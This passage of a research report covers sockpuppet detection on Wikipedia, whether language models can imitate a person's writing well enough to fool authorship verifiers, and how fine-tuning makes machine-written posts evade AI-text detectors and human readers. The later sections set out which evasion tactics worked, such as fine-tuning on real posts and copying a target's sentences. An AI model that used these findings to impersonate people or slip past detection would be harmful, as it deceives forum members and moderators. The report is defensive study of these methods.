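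The model converts each edit into a list of numbers, called a style embedding, so that edits by one author lie close together. It trains on sets of three edits, two by the sockpuppet's owner and one by someone else, and adjusts to bring the owner's two edits closer to each other than either is to the third. A small classifier then predicts which edits are the owner's.

The researchers tested four methods on 1,355 investigations that they had kept out of the training:

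| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, no training on old cases | 0.66 | 60% | 68% |
| Style model, no training on old cases | 0.68 | 60% | 70% |
| Style model, trained on pooled old cases | 0.63 | 51% | 75% |
| Style model, prepared with Reptile | 0.79 | 69% | 71% |

Pooling the old cases gave worse results than ignoring them, which supports the idea that habits differ from one puppetmaster to another. Reptile raised precision by about ten points but barely changed recall, so its main benefit was fewer false accusations. It also worked about as well in small cases, with an AUC of 0.79 in those with 10 to 19 guilty edits.

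### Older scores

Earlier studies of Wikipedia reported seemingly better F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only if both are. Solorio and colleagues reached an F1 of 73, and Sakib and Spezzano reached 82 in 2022, compared with 67 for the Reptile model.

The tasks differed, however. Solorio and colleagues compared pairs of editors using their comments on discussion pages, which averaged 529 characters, more than ten times the length of an edit summary. The editors had also written about 83 comments each. In one case, both the main account and its sockpuppet left out the space after a full stop, a habit that would hardly ever show in a summary of a few words.

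An F1 score also depends on the proportion of guilty cases. Of the 623 cases that Solorio and colleagues used, 305 were confirmed sockpuppets, so a program that called every pair guilty would have scored about 66. The same approach would score about 51 on Raszewski and De Kock's test, where 34% of the edits came from sockpuppets. Sakib and Spezzano gave their detector information about behaviour as well as writing. Neither of the older studies kept the main account separate from its sockpuppets in training.

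### Edits that look alike

About a quarter of all the edits had no summary, and sockpuppets made 64% of these. Since sockpuppets made only about a third of all the edits, they left the summary blank on nearly half of their own, compared with about one in seven for everybody else. A blank summary is therefore weak evidence that an account is a sockpuppet, but it cannot show who operates the account, because all blank summaries are the same.

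Most of the gap between the AUC of 0.79 and a perfect 1 comes from edits that do have a summary, though. Raszewski and De Kock calculated that a detector that guessed on every blank summary and got everything else right would have an AUC of 0.97.

Many of those summaries are conventional. In one case, the sockpuppets' summaries usually consisted of the name of the section they had edited. The detector correctly found the owner's habit, but many honest editors shared it, and the AUC was only 0.61. In another case, the sockpuppets wrote a couple of words at most and usually nothing, and the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. In two cases with more distinctive summaries, Reptile raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.83 and from 0.69 to 0.91.

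This kind of error is worse for a wrongly accused editor than random mistakes would be. Random mistakes would average out over an innocent person's many edits, leaving a low score. But someone who always writes the same conventional summary as a sockpuppet will look guilty on edit after edit, so examining more of their edits will not help.

### From one edit in three to one in a hundred

The test's precision of 69% applies only to a collection in which a third of the edits are guilty. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the share of innocent edits that the detector wrongly flagged:

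false-positive rate = 0.708 × (0.344 / 0.656) × (0.306 / 0.694) ≈ 0.16

Suppose a moderator ran the detector on 10,000 recent edits to look for more of a puppetmaster's accounts, and the puppetmaster had made 100 (1%) of those edits. The detector would catch about 71 of them, but it would also flag about 16% of the other 9,900 edits, or about 1,620. Its precision would be about 4%, because the puppetmaster would have made only 71 of the roughly 1,690 flagged edits.

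This is an approximation because the published figures are averages over 1,355 investigations and are not exactly consistent with one another. For instance, the reported accuracy of 77.5% implies a false-positive rate closer to 19%, but the precision is still just under 4% at that rate.

The same detector would be much more useful on accounts already accused of sockpuppetry. Of the 410 real investigations in Solorio and colleagues' collection, 305 (74%) ended in confirmation. If three quarters of accused accounts are guilty and the false-positive rate is 16%, about 93% of flags would be right. That estimate is too optimistic, because the innocent edits in the test came from arbitrary people who had worked on the same articles, not from people suspected because they resembled the sockpuppets. Agreeing with every accusation would already be right 74% of the time.

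Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their tool cannot replace human investigators. They suggest using it as additional evidence in an open case or to prompt people to start one. They also warn that it could expose harmless second accounts. Wikipedia lets people use a separate account if their edits could lead to persecution, and a tool that linked the two accounts could endanger them.

### Pages and timing

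Two projects have used where and when people edit to look for sockpuppets. Wikimedia (2020) examined 996 known sockpuppet groups and found that in 59% of them, investigators could have started from any account and found all the others by following shared pages. In most of the rest, they could have found part of the group this way. As with the ban evaders, the figure probably overstates how well the method works, because investigators already look for shared pages when they identify these groups.

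The foundation's researchers built a tool that gives a CheckUser a list of accounts similar to a suspect's. They decided against a model that labels accounts as sockpuppets because they thought it would mostly learn to recognise abusive accounts. They also noted that earlier studies had tested such models on samples that were half sockpuppets, which made the results look better than they would be on the real site. The tool relies on pages that both accounts have edited, so it is less likely to expose people who keep a second account for safety and follow the advice to edit different articles with it. The foundation paused the tool's deployment in July 2023.

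Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish (2026), in *FISSION*, reused Raszewski and De Kock's data and got much higher scores. Their method cuts each account's history into consecutive pieces and trains a model, without using any verdicts, to recognise which pieces belong to the same account. A classifier then learns from labelled sockpuppets. Across 3.3 million accounts, 4% of them sockpuppets, it reached an AUC of 0.945, with 91% precision and 75% recall. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, so even if only 1% of accounts were sockpuppets, about 70% of those flagged would be sockpuppets.

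The method predicts whether an account is a sockpuppet, but not whose. Yang and colleagues caution that their results are not directly comparable with Raszewski and De Kock's, and that they settled parts of the method after seeing overall results on the test data. Among accounts with at least ten edits, removing the features for timing and for how an account spread its edits over pages cut accuracy from 95.3% to 84.9%, while removing the summaries' wording cut it only to 94.8%.

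Timing and pages may not work so well elsewhere, because Raszewski and De Kock collected all of the sockpuppets' edits but only a sample of edits by ordinary editors. An honest editor with thousands of edits may therefore appear to have made only one, and any gaps between sampled edits are much longer than the real gaps. The model may have partly learned to tell complete histories from incomplete ones. Its AUC was 0.68 on accounts with just one edit, which make up 74% of the total and have no timing to examine.

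The "innocent" label is also uncertain, because it means only that nobody has confirmed the account as a sockpuppet. More than 23,000 accounts were labeled both "innocent" and "sockpuppet", probably because some appeared as ordinary editors in one case and as sockpuppets in another. Yang and colleagues counted them all as sockpuppets.

Raszewski and De Kock did not test their detector on edits written by language models, but they expect puppetmasters to use such models to rewrite their summaries or to do all the editing. A model would probably leave few summaries blank, and it would not omit the space after a full stop unless the owner wanted it to. Its summaries might well be conventional, and the detector already confuses conventional summaries by different people. The choice of articles would be harder to disguise, because anyone who wants to change what Wikipedia says about a subject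 has to edit the pages about it.

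## Can a language model copy one person's writing style?

Sockpuppet investigators look for one writer behind several accounts, whereas detecting impersonation means checking whether a new writer is using a familiar name. If an AI agent takes over a moderator's account or opens a lookalike, stylometry can expose it only if its posts differ measurably from the moderator's own. The agent can read years of those posts before it writes anything, so stylometry's usefulness depends heavily on how well the agent can copy the moderator's style.

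Style-comparison software has rejected most of the imitations that researchers have made with language models, but it accepted about a third of those made by one recent model. The tests generally used several hundred words of text, far more than a typical scam announcement contains.

### People imitating people

After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world, he emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case. Starbuck had noticed that his wife often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists still recognised the fraud because the couple used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

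*Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (Brennan and Greenstadt, 2009) tested whether untrained people could imitate a writer well enough to fool authorship recognition software. Fifteen volunteers each submitted about 5,000 words of their own formal writing, such as essays and work reports. They then read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and wrote about 500 words describing their own day in his style.

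The researchers gave the results to three programs. One counted word lengths, letters and punctuation, another used general measures such as sentence length and readability, and the third looked at which synonyms a writer chose. On honest writing, the programs identified the right author 95%, 79% and 92% of the time, respectively. They attributed 68% to 91% of the imitations to McCarthy, depending on the program.

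These programs did authorship attribution, which means choosing the most likely author from a list. They had to choose someone even if nobody on the list was a good match. The list usually had two to five people, and McCarthy was the only novelist. The volunteers' known writing consisted of essays and reports, while both *The Road* and the imitations were third-person stories. A program could therefore have picked McCarthy partly because the passage was a story.

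Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, repeated the experiment with 45 paid writers, and up to 67% of the imitations succeeded. Imitations succeeded only about half as often against the strongest program, which measured 557 features, including the frequencies of 403 function words, as against the others. The imitators mostly changed things a reader notices. They wrote shorter sentences with simpler words, and said they tried to sound grim.

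Neither experiment had a control group of people who wrote a new passage without disguising their style. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) added one in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*. With ten possible authors, their program correctly identified the writers of 37% of the undisguised essays and 22% of those imitating McCarthy. Imitation did hide people's own style, but the program was already wrong about most of the undisguised essays. The earlier experiments had measured normal accuracy on the volunteers' old documents, which often shared topics, and so probably overstated the effect of disguise.

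The replication did not measure how often the imitations passed as McCarthy's. Its control group is still a useful warning for moderators, because the software may not recognize a member's writing when the subject and purpose are new.

### How software verifies an author

A moderator who doubts an account usually has one person in mind, so the task is authorship verification rather than attribution, and the result can be that this person did not write the posts. Zeng and Nini tested six verification methods from two families.

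The simplest compares short strings of characters, called n-grams. It cuts each text into every possible run of, say, nine characters, so "to be honest" yields "to be hon", "o be hone", " be hones" and "be honest". The similarity of two texts is then:

similarity = distinct strings found in both texts / distinct strings in the text that has fewer

N-gram tracing measures the share of strings in the questioned text, which is usually the shorter one, that also occur in the known writing. It picks up favourite phrases, spacing and punctuation without analysing grammar.

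Two people who discuss hardware wallets will share many strings even if their styles differ, so the software first hides the subject matter by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their word class. It keeps function words and punctuation. "The server crashed again, but it's fine" becomes roughly "The NOUN VERB ADVERB, but it's ADJECTIVE".

The ranking-based impostors method tests whether a person wrote a questioned text by comparing it with their known writing and with "impostors", which are texts by other people, preferably ones that resemble the known writing. In each of 25 rounds, the software picks some features and some impostors at random, then ranks the impostors and the known writing by similarity to the questioned text. If the known writing keeps ranking near the top, the software reports that the same person probably wrote both.

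A third method, LambdaG, models a person's grammar. After hiding the subject matter, it estimates how often this person follows one short sequence of function words and punctuation with another, and does the same for a reference population. The score is:

λ = log (probability of the text under the person's grammar / probability of the text under other people's grammars)

If a member follows a comma with "but" 30% of the time and other people do so 15% of the time, each ", but" in the questioned text doubles the ratio and raises the score. If the member follows a comma with "which" half as often as others do, each ", which" halves the ratio. No single choice proves much, but a few hundred words contain many. An investigator can also see which choices produced the score.

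The other family consists of neural networks. LUAR and STAR turn a text into a style embedding, as the Wikipedia detector in the previous section did, after training on many writers. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two texts, the usual measure of how far apart they are is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and grows as their directions diverge. Researchers commonly use versions of LUAR trained on Reddit posts, so forum writing resembles the training data. A third network, AdHominem, processes a text's characters, words and sentences and learns which parts to weigh most. The results of all three networks are hard to explain.

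Scores from six methods are not directly comparable, so Zeng and Nini converted them into likelihood ratios, which forensic scientists use to express the strength of evidence:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the author is the same / probability of this score if the author is different

They estimated these from pairs of texts with known authors. The logarithm of the ratio is positive if the evidence favours the same author, negative if it favours different authors, and near zero if it barely favours either.

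The likelihood ratio multiplies the moderator's initial odds. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 that a colleague still controls an account, and a strange message from it has a likelihood ratio of 1/20. The odds fall to 5 to 1. The colleague probably wrote the message, but the moderator has good reason to phone them.

### GPT-4o against six verifiers

Zeng and Nini tested whether someone without special skills could forge messages that these methods would accept. They used chats and text messages by 46 people, tweets by 60 people in the UK, and emails by 76 employees of Enron, an energy company whose messages became public after its collapse. For each Twitter user, they set aside about 2,000 words as known writing and 500 as the text whose authorship was in question.

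In each collection, the researchers picked one additional writer at random and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite that person's text in the style of each target. Every imitation in a collection had the same content, so differences between the scores came from style. They instructed the model in four ways, from a single sentence to a procedure with several stages of planning and drafting.

They also checked how often each method rejected genuine texts by people other than the target, which shows whether a deliberate imitation is harder to reject than a stranger's ordinary writing.

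| Method | Result on GPT-4o's imitations |
|---|---|
| N-gram tracing | Mostly rejected them; on emails, 40% more often than strangers' genuine texts |
| Ranking-based impostors | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than strangers' texts |
| LambdaG | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than strangers' texts |
| AdHominem | Scores near zero, so often undecided |
| LUAR | Rejected them more often than strangers' texts; on emails, 69% more often |
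| STAR | Rejected them more often and more firmly than strangers' texts |

The methods rejected tweets most firmly and emails least firmly. More elaborate instructions brought no consistent gain for any method or type of text.

The 69% figure also points to a weakness in LUAR. If LUAR rejected imitations 69% more often than strangers' genuine emails, it can have rejected at most 59% of the strangers' emails (100/1.69), because no rejection rate can exceed 100%. It therefore mistook at least two in five of them for the target's own. An Enron colleague writing normally would have passed as the target more often than GPT-4o did when imitating the target. By the same reasoning, n-gram tracing rejected at most 71% of strangers' emails.

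The rejection rate for imitations doesn't measure how often the software rejects a member's own new posts. A moderator would need to know this too, because a method that rejected every text would catch every impersonator but also accuse every member.

In an earlier experiment, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025, *Catch Me If You Can?*) gave models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 five writing samples and a summary of what to write for each of 400 ordinary writers, 100 of them Reddit users. The researchers evaluated the imitations with their own attribution and verification models, style measures and an AI-text detector. The imitations came closer to the target's style in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts, where they tended to sound generic. Giving the models more samples helped only a little.

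The verification model in that study was right about 88% of the time on genuine Reddit posts, which averaged 333 words. This suggests that forum posts of this length contain enough of a person's style to verify authorship, and that the imitations did lack that style.

### Why the imitations stood out

It is odd that software should find a deliberate imitation easier to reject than a stranger's text. Zeng and Nini suspected that GPT-4o's wording was too varied, and measured this in three ways:

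- **Share of different words.** A post of 100 words that uses 60 different ones scores 0.6.
- **Entropy.** If p is a word's share of the text, the entropy is −Σ p log p, added up over all the different words. It is high when a text spreads its use over many words and low when it leans on a few.
- **Compressed size.** A repetitive text compresses to a smaller size, like the repetitive action records in *TRACE-Bot*.

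GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the target's own on all three measures in all three collections. People reuse the same phrases and constructions without noticing, and these repetitions are much of what a verifier uses to identify an author. GPT-4o had samples of the target's phrases but did not repeat them as the target would have.

This explanation is convincing for n-gram tracing, which directly counts shared strings, but it is a conjecture for LUAR and STAR. Zeng and Nini suggest that these networks may also be responding to general signs of machine writing, so that their rejection of an imitation depends little on the target. The networks were not trained to do this, but texts by a model may lie far from everything that people write. The suggestion fits Roytburg and Ippolito's finding, described earlier, that the wording of simulated agents identified the underlying model much more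 reliably than the character it was playing.

If the conjecture is right, a verifier will also reject a real moderator who has started to polish announcements with a chatbot. It would in a sense be correct to report a change of author, but nobody would have stolen the account. Moderators who openly use LLMs this way would have to exclude those posts from any comparison.

The evidence on variety is also limited. All the imitations in a collection were rewritings of one person's text, so some of their vocabulary came from that person, and comparing them with the targets cannot fully separate GPT-4o's habits from that writer's. The evidence also comes from only one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and the researchers ran with its default settings.

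### Six newer models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were available in January 2026. Their material was Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each, and the experiment had four steps:

1. They compared six embedding models on 2,144 reviewers who had written at least six reviews each. A version of LUAR separated pairs by one reviewer from pairs by two reviewers best, with an AUC of 0.96. Two reviews by one person were 0.20 apart on average and two by different people 0.37. The threshold that best divided the two groups was 0.2648.
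2. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style. No two reviews by any of these people were further apart than the threshold.
3. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words, and had it write a new review of a different kind of product. With two sets of reviews per person and two prompts, one simple and one detailed, each model wrote 400 reviews.
4. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the reviews that the model had seen was below 0.2648.

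| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, detailed prompt | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% |

Claude's imitations were on average about as far from the target as a review by a random other person. Imitations by both GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok were further away. This pattern, which Zeng and Nini also found with LUAR on a different type of text, appeared in models released more than a year after GPT-4o. The detailed prompt made little difference, except that it made Grok's imitations worse.

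The threshold misclassifies roughly one pair in ten, if the distances follow bell curves with the averages and separation that Gupta and Ishihara report. So a random stranger's review would pass more often than an imitation by any of the models except Gemini. This comparison is approximate, because the imitations were compared with three reviews by an unusually consistent writer, while the benchmark used single pairs by ordinary reviewers.

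If a moderator used software with a one-in-ten error rate to check 500 established members every month, it would wrongly flag about 50 of them each month, even if nobody had stolen an account.

### Copied sentences

Gemini 3 Pro's lead came mostly from copying. Gupta and Ishihara counted sentences in the imitations that exactly matched a sentence in the reviews the model had seen. Gemini's reviews contained 743 such matches with the simple prompt and 690 with the detailed one, or between three and four per review. None of the other five models had more than 47. When the researchers compared one half of each person's own reviews with the other half, they found 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

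Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. The researchers measured this by listing every run of three consecutive words in two sentences, then dividing the number of runs the sentences shared by the number of different runs in both. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The first sentence has seven runs, the second has eight, and they share five. That makes ten different runs, so the score is 5/10, or 0.5.

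For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara then took the highest score of any pair of sentences. These scores averaged 0.33 when they compared reviewers with themselves and at least 0.90 for Gemini. The other models averaged 0.09 to 0.29, so they repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. Stock phrases are part of a person's style, and the models mostly either missed them or, in Gemini's case, copied whole sentences.

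The detailed prompt included an instruction not to copy, which nearly eliminated copying by Grok and GPT 5.2 Pro but barely changed Gemini's. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini succeeded largely by reusing text rather than imitating style, and they regard Claude, which ranked second, as closer to a real imitator. They recommend that anyone who measures imitation with embeddings also check for copied text.

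A forum would have less reason to care about the distinction between copying a member's sentences and imitating their style, since a post made partly of old sentences can pass a verifier and may well sound right to the member's friends. But a moderator can detect copying without stylometry by searching the member's old posts for the suspicious sentences. People repeat themselves, so one familiar catchphrase proves nothing. Three or four complete sentences from earlier posts in a new one would be unusual, especially if the new post is about something else.

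### Who is easy to copy

Some reviewers were much easier to imitate than others, and the best predictor was how consistently a person wrote. Gupta and Ishihara calculated the rank correlation between how much a person's own reviews varied and how far the imitations were from those reviews. A rank correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rank people in the same order. It was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for the GPT models and Grok. For DeepSeek, it was 0.23 and not statistically significant.

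Reviewers with unusual styles were neither easier nor harder to imitate. The distance between a reviewer's style and those of the most similar reviewers did not predict how successful any model's imitations were. Topic similarity mattered consistently only for Gemini, probably because it had more to copy when the subjects were close.

The link with consistency may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used the same version of LUAR to measure both the spread of the reviews and the success of the imitations. They recognised this risk when they studied topics, and used other measures there. Still, a regular pattern is plausibly easier to pick up from three examples than an irregular one.

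When a moderator always writes in the same way, a verifier can check posts against a narrow range of styles, and the moderator's own posts rarely look suspicious. But consistency also makes the moderator easier to imitate. Since all 100 reviewers were chosen for consistency, Gemini's 32.5% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary members.

### Short messages and shared announcements

The tests gave the verifiers good conditions. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) says that, to identify an author, software normally needs several thousand words of known writing and usually at least several hundred words of questioned text. Each text should have a single author, and the questioned text should not be heavily edited. The known and questioned writing should also be of a similar kind, because people write differently depending on the genre, the level of formality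 and even how they enter the text.

A fake announcement on a project's chat server can be hard to detect by comparing it with the moderator's known writing. It may be only 40 words long. Genuine announcements are often formal, and several people may have drafted them, while the moderator's known writing consists of jokes and quick replies, so even a real announcement might look like someone else's work. The safest reference would be the moderator's earlier announcements, if enough of them exist and the moderator wrote them alone.

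Moderators can partly make up for short messages by pooling them, as Zeng and Nini did with tweets and chats. Pooling suits cases where a lookalike account chats for weeks or a thief quietly keeps a stolen account. It would not have helped at Rocket Pool, because the theft would have been over before the intruder had written 500 words.

Pooling messages can also hide when an account was taken over. If a thief posts for two days and a moderator checks a month of messages, most of the text will be the real member's and the result will probably look normal. Checking only the last two days avoids this but leaves less text to analyze.

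Product reviews are also an imperfect substitute for forum posts. A 700-word review is a monologue, while much of a forum consists of replies, where people quote each other and pick up each other's expressions. Wang, Tripto and colleagues used Reddit posts, but they chose texts of controlled length, and many real replies are much shorter.

### Stronger imitators

Zeng and Nini, like Gupta and Ishihara, chose to study attackers with little skill. Neither team trained a model on the target's writing, although Gupta and Ishihara say this has worked well for producing personalised text. Zeng and Nini excluded it because it takes substantial data and resources. That makes sense when the target is a private person with a few emails online, but a moderator who has posted for ten years may have published hundreds of thousands of words, far more than the 2,100 that Gupta and Ishihara gave each model.

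More determined attackers may do considerably better than Zeng and Nini's results suggest. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), who reported that impersonation attacks with open language models succeeded against verification systems up to 78% of the time. That figure is a maximum, so it does not describe a typical attack.

The models in all these studies are also older than those available in December 2026. Gupta and Ishihara call their results a snapshot and recommend repeating such tests regularly. Their study used different texts, scores and thresholds from Zeng and Nini's, so comparing the two cannot show whether models are getting better at copying a person's style. The ranking in January 2026 did not simply follow general ability, since GPT 5.2 Pro never passed while Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes did.

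An impersonator may only need to fool people, not software. Neither study asked people to judge the imitations, and Gupta and Ishihara warn that a reader is probably much easier to deceive than a verifier. For almost three years, Starbuck's emails convinced some of the people who knew his wife best that she had written them. Members of a busy server know a moderator far less well, and few have reason to compare a new message with old ones if the name and badge are right.

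## Telling machine-written posts from human ones

A detector of machine-written text measures whether a post resembles what models write or what people write in general, so it needs no samples of a member's earlier writing. It can therefore check posts from new accounts and invented people, which don't have enough known writing for a style verifier. The best detectors now do very well on long texts. Detectors do much worse on short replies and on text from models trained on real posts, and they often flag honest members who use AI to polish their writing.

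### A classifier against nine models

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can pass as ordinary social media users. They adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, by replacing the human judge with a classifier.

The researchers took 20 real replies each from 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, then wrote one-sentence replies to the same messages in each user's style. For each model, they mixed its replies with an equal number of human messages and trained BERT, a small language model often used to sort texts, to tell them apart. They measured BERT's accuracy on texts it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%.

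The paper contains several accuracy figures because the researchers made the replies harder to detect in stages:

| How the models wrote the replies | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| With a description of the user, the usual method | At least 85% for every model and platform |
| With the best combination of aids for each model | Mostly 75% to 85% for the models that were hardest to detect |
| As above, then choosing the most human-looking of several drafts | Typically 5 to 10 points lower again, but never down to 50% |

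The paper's introduction and discussion give a range of 70% to 80%, which fits the later stages but not the first, so it describes an imitator who has made some effort.

Machine-written replies on X were the hardest to detect, and those on Reddit were generally the easiest. The most convincing models had no instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. This training seems to leave habits that a classifier can pick up. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more convincing than one with 8 billion.

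Describing the user to the model made no difference or made its replies slightly easier to detect. Showing the model some of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding related earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the text it should produce. It made several assistant models harder to detect but some of the raw models easier to detect.

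### What still gave the replies away

Even the best replies differed from human ones in emotion. Toxicity, a score for how rude or hostile a text is, remained among the strongest signs of machine writing on X and Reddit. The models also used positive emotional words at a different rate than people did on Bluesky and X, and negative emotional words at a different rate on Reddit. Average word length became the most useful single feature on all three platforms, though no reader would notice it in one reply.

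These signs may be less useful for detecting someone who impersonates a moderator. Moderators often write calmly, especially in announcements, so an impostor has less emotion to imitate.

The replies that were hardest to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had said. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the typical similarity on Reddit fell from 0.25 to 0.20. A member's friends might notice opinions the member doesn't hold, even when a classifier can't tell that the prose is machine-written. But two honest people would also answer the same post differently, so 0.20 is hard to interpret.

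The researchers trained the classifier on replies by the model it had to detect, an advantage that a forum would lack. Its data also contained equal numbers of human and machine replies. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimated the share of machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. The share was small overall but reached 9% in some communities in some months. If 9% of replies are machine-written and a classifier correctly labels about 75% of each kind, its precision is 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.2275), or about 23%, so people would have written more than three in four of the replies it flags.

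That estimate applies to judging a single reply. *Machines in the Crowd?* also found that a small fraction of users often accounted for much of the machine-written text, so a moderator would do better to examine many posts by one account.

### Models trained on real tweets

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, examined fine-tuning more closely. They compared tweets by unmodified models with tweets by versions that they had trained on real ones. The tweets concerned 11 disputed topics, such as abortion and Brexit, and the human tweets all dated from before March 2022, so few if any came from a modern chatbot. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show the largest fall:

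| Who or what judged the tweets | Accuracy, unmodified GPT-4o | Accuracy, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on tweets by the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The first row is a best case for the defender, because a forum would not have the impostor's fine-tuned model and would have to train its classifier on something else. When Dawkins and colleagues trained the classifier on tweets by unmodified GPT-4o, it was right about only 50.5% of the tweets from the fine-tuned version. The commercial detector also performed at about chance. None of the four ready-made detectors exceeded 61% accuracy on any fine-tuned model.

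Two differences between the studies may explain why Pagan and colleagues got mixed results from fine-tuning. All four models in *When Detection Fails* were assistants, the type that fine-tuning also tended to help in the earlier experiment. Pagan and colleagues also added fine-tuning after giving the models examples and context, which left less room for improvement.

A smaller experiment by Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, points to the same conclusion. Their classifier sorted English replies on X into those written by humans, by the model Qwen3 8B and by a fine-tuned version of it. Its F1 score was 0.80 for the unmodified model's replies but only 0.64 for the fine-tuned model's, about the same as for the human replies. Qwen3 8B is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

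An operator with modest resources can run an account that sounds human in general. Imitating a particular member is harder, as the tests with GPT-4o and the newer models in the previous section showed. *When Detection Fails* did not test this kind of imitation, and its models date from 2024.

### Why comments are harder than posts

A common kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, uses a language model to calculate how likely each word was, given the words before it. It then compares the total with what the language model would expect on average:

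score = (Σ log p(word) − Σ expected log p) / √(Σ variance of log p)

Here p(word) is the probability the language model gave to the word that actually came next. The expected value and variance cover all the words that could have come next. People choose unlikely words more often than models do, so a high score suggests machine writing.

Short texts are also difficult because of this formula. If every word carries about the same evidence, the top of the fraction grows in proportion to the number of words, n, while the bottom grows only with √n, so the gap between human and machine scores grows with √n. The gap for a 400-word post is four times as wide as for a 25-word comment.

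Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested two such detectors on Reddit text in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They took real posts from before ChatGPT and had four models write matching posts and replies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were in wide use in 2024 and 2025, and GLM-5.2 came out in 2026. The ranges below run from the hardest model to detect to the easiest.

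| Detector | AUC on posts | AUC on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.875 to 0.966 | 0.552 to 0.794 |
| Binoculars, which uses two language models | 0.896 to 0.967 | 0.698 to 0.939 |

Comments written by GPT-4o were the easiest to detect and those by GLM-5.2 were among the hardest, so results for GPT-4o probably overstate how well a detector would work on current models.

These figures also exclude texts under 200 characters, which Ibrahim and Zaki considered too short to score reliably. In 2024 and 2025, only 44% of comments in advice communities and 27% in hobby communities were long enough. A 40-word fake announcement would just about meet the minimum.

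Detection accuracy depends on genre as well as length. In *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025) separated human from machine text with 79% to 100% accuracy, using samples of only ten sentences. The samples were encyclopedia-style summaries, which people write in much the same way, so a model's habits stand out. Forum members share no such style. Some write in lower case without full stops, and others write small essays.

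### What human readers manage

Members read each other's posts all day, so they might notice something that software misses. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collective Turing Test*, using Reddit threads from December 2023. They had either GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B write a version of each thread with different wording but the same number of comments, usernames and order of replies, and roughly the same length for each comment.

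Participants saw the two versions side by side, with between 1 and 16 comments each, and had to pick the human one. After the researchers removed people who had failed attention checks, 203 participants remained, and 39% of their 1,205 judgements were wrong. Participants picked the human thread 66% of the time against GPT-4o but only 56% against Llama 3, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Longer threads did not reliably help them.

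The researchers asked participants how they had decided, and analysed the answers of the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time. These participants mostly mentioned style, such as writing that was too formal or polished. Some also noticed that the supposed users agreed with each other too much, or explained things at unnecessary length.

These 58 were probably not much better judges than the others. Each participant judged about six pairs, so scoring 80% meant getting at least five right. If everyone had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 51 of the 203 would have done that well by luck. Their clues are plausible, but a forum could not assume that its most confident members are its best detectors.

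A forum member also has a harder task than the participants did, because nobody places a real thread next to a fake one or tells the member that one of them is fake. In the tweet experiment, readers judged single messages and did worse against the fine-tuned model than these participants did against either model.

People looking for AI can become too quick to suspect it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that judges whether pictures and other media are authentic. The odds that its members would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. Their accuracy on AI items improved at a similar rate, as would be expected if they were just answering "AI" more often. The study did not cover text, but the same drift in a forum would mean more accusations against honest members.

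### Current models as detectors

General-purpose models used to be bad at detecting machine-written text and are now about as good as specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models single documents, without tools or comparison texts, and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right about the prose 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 94%.

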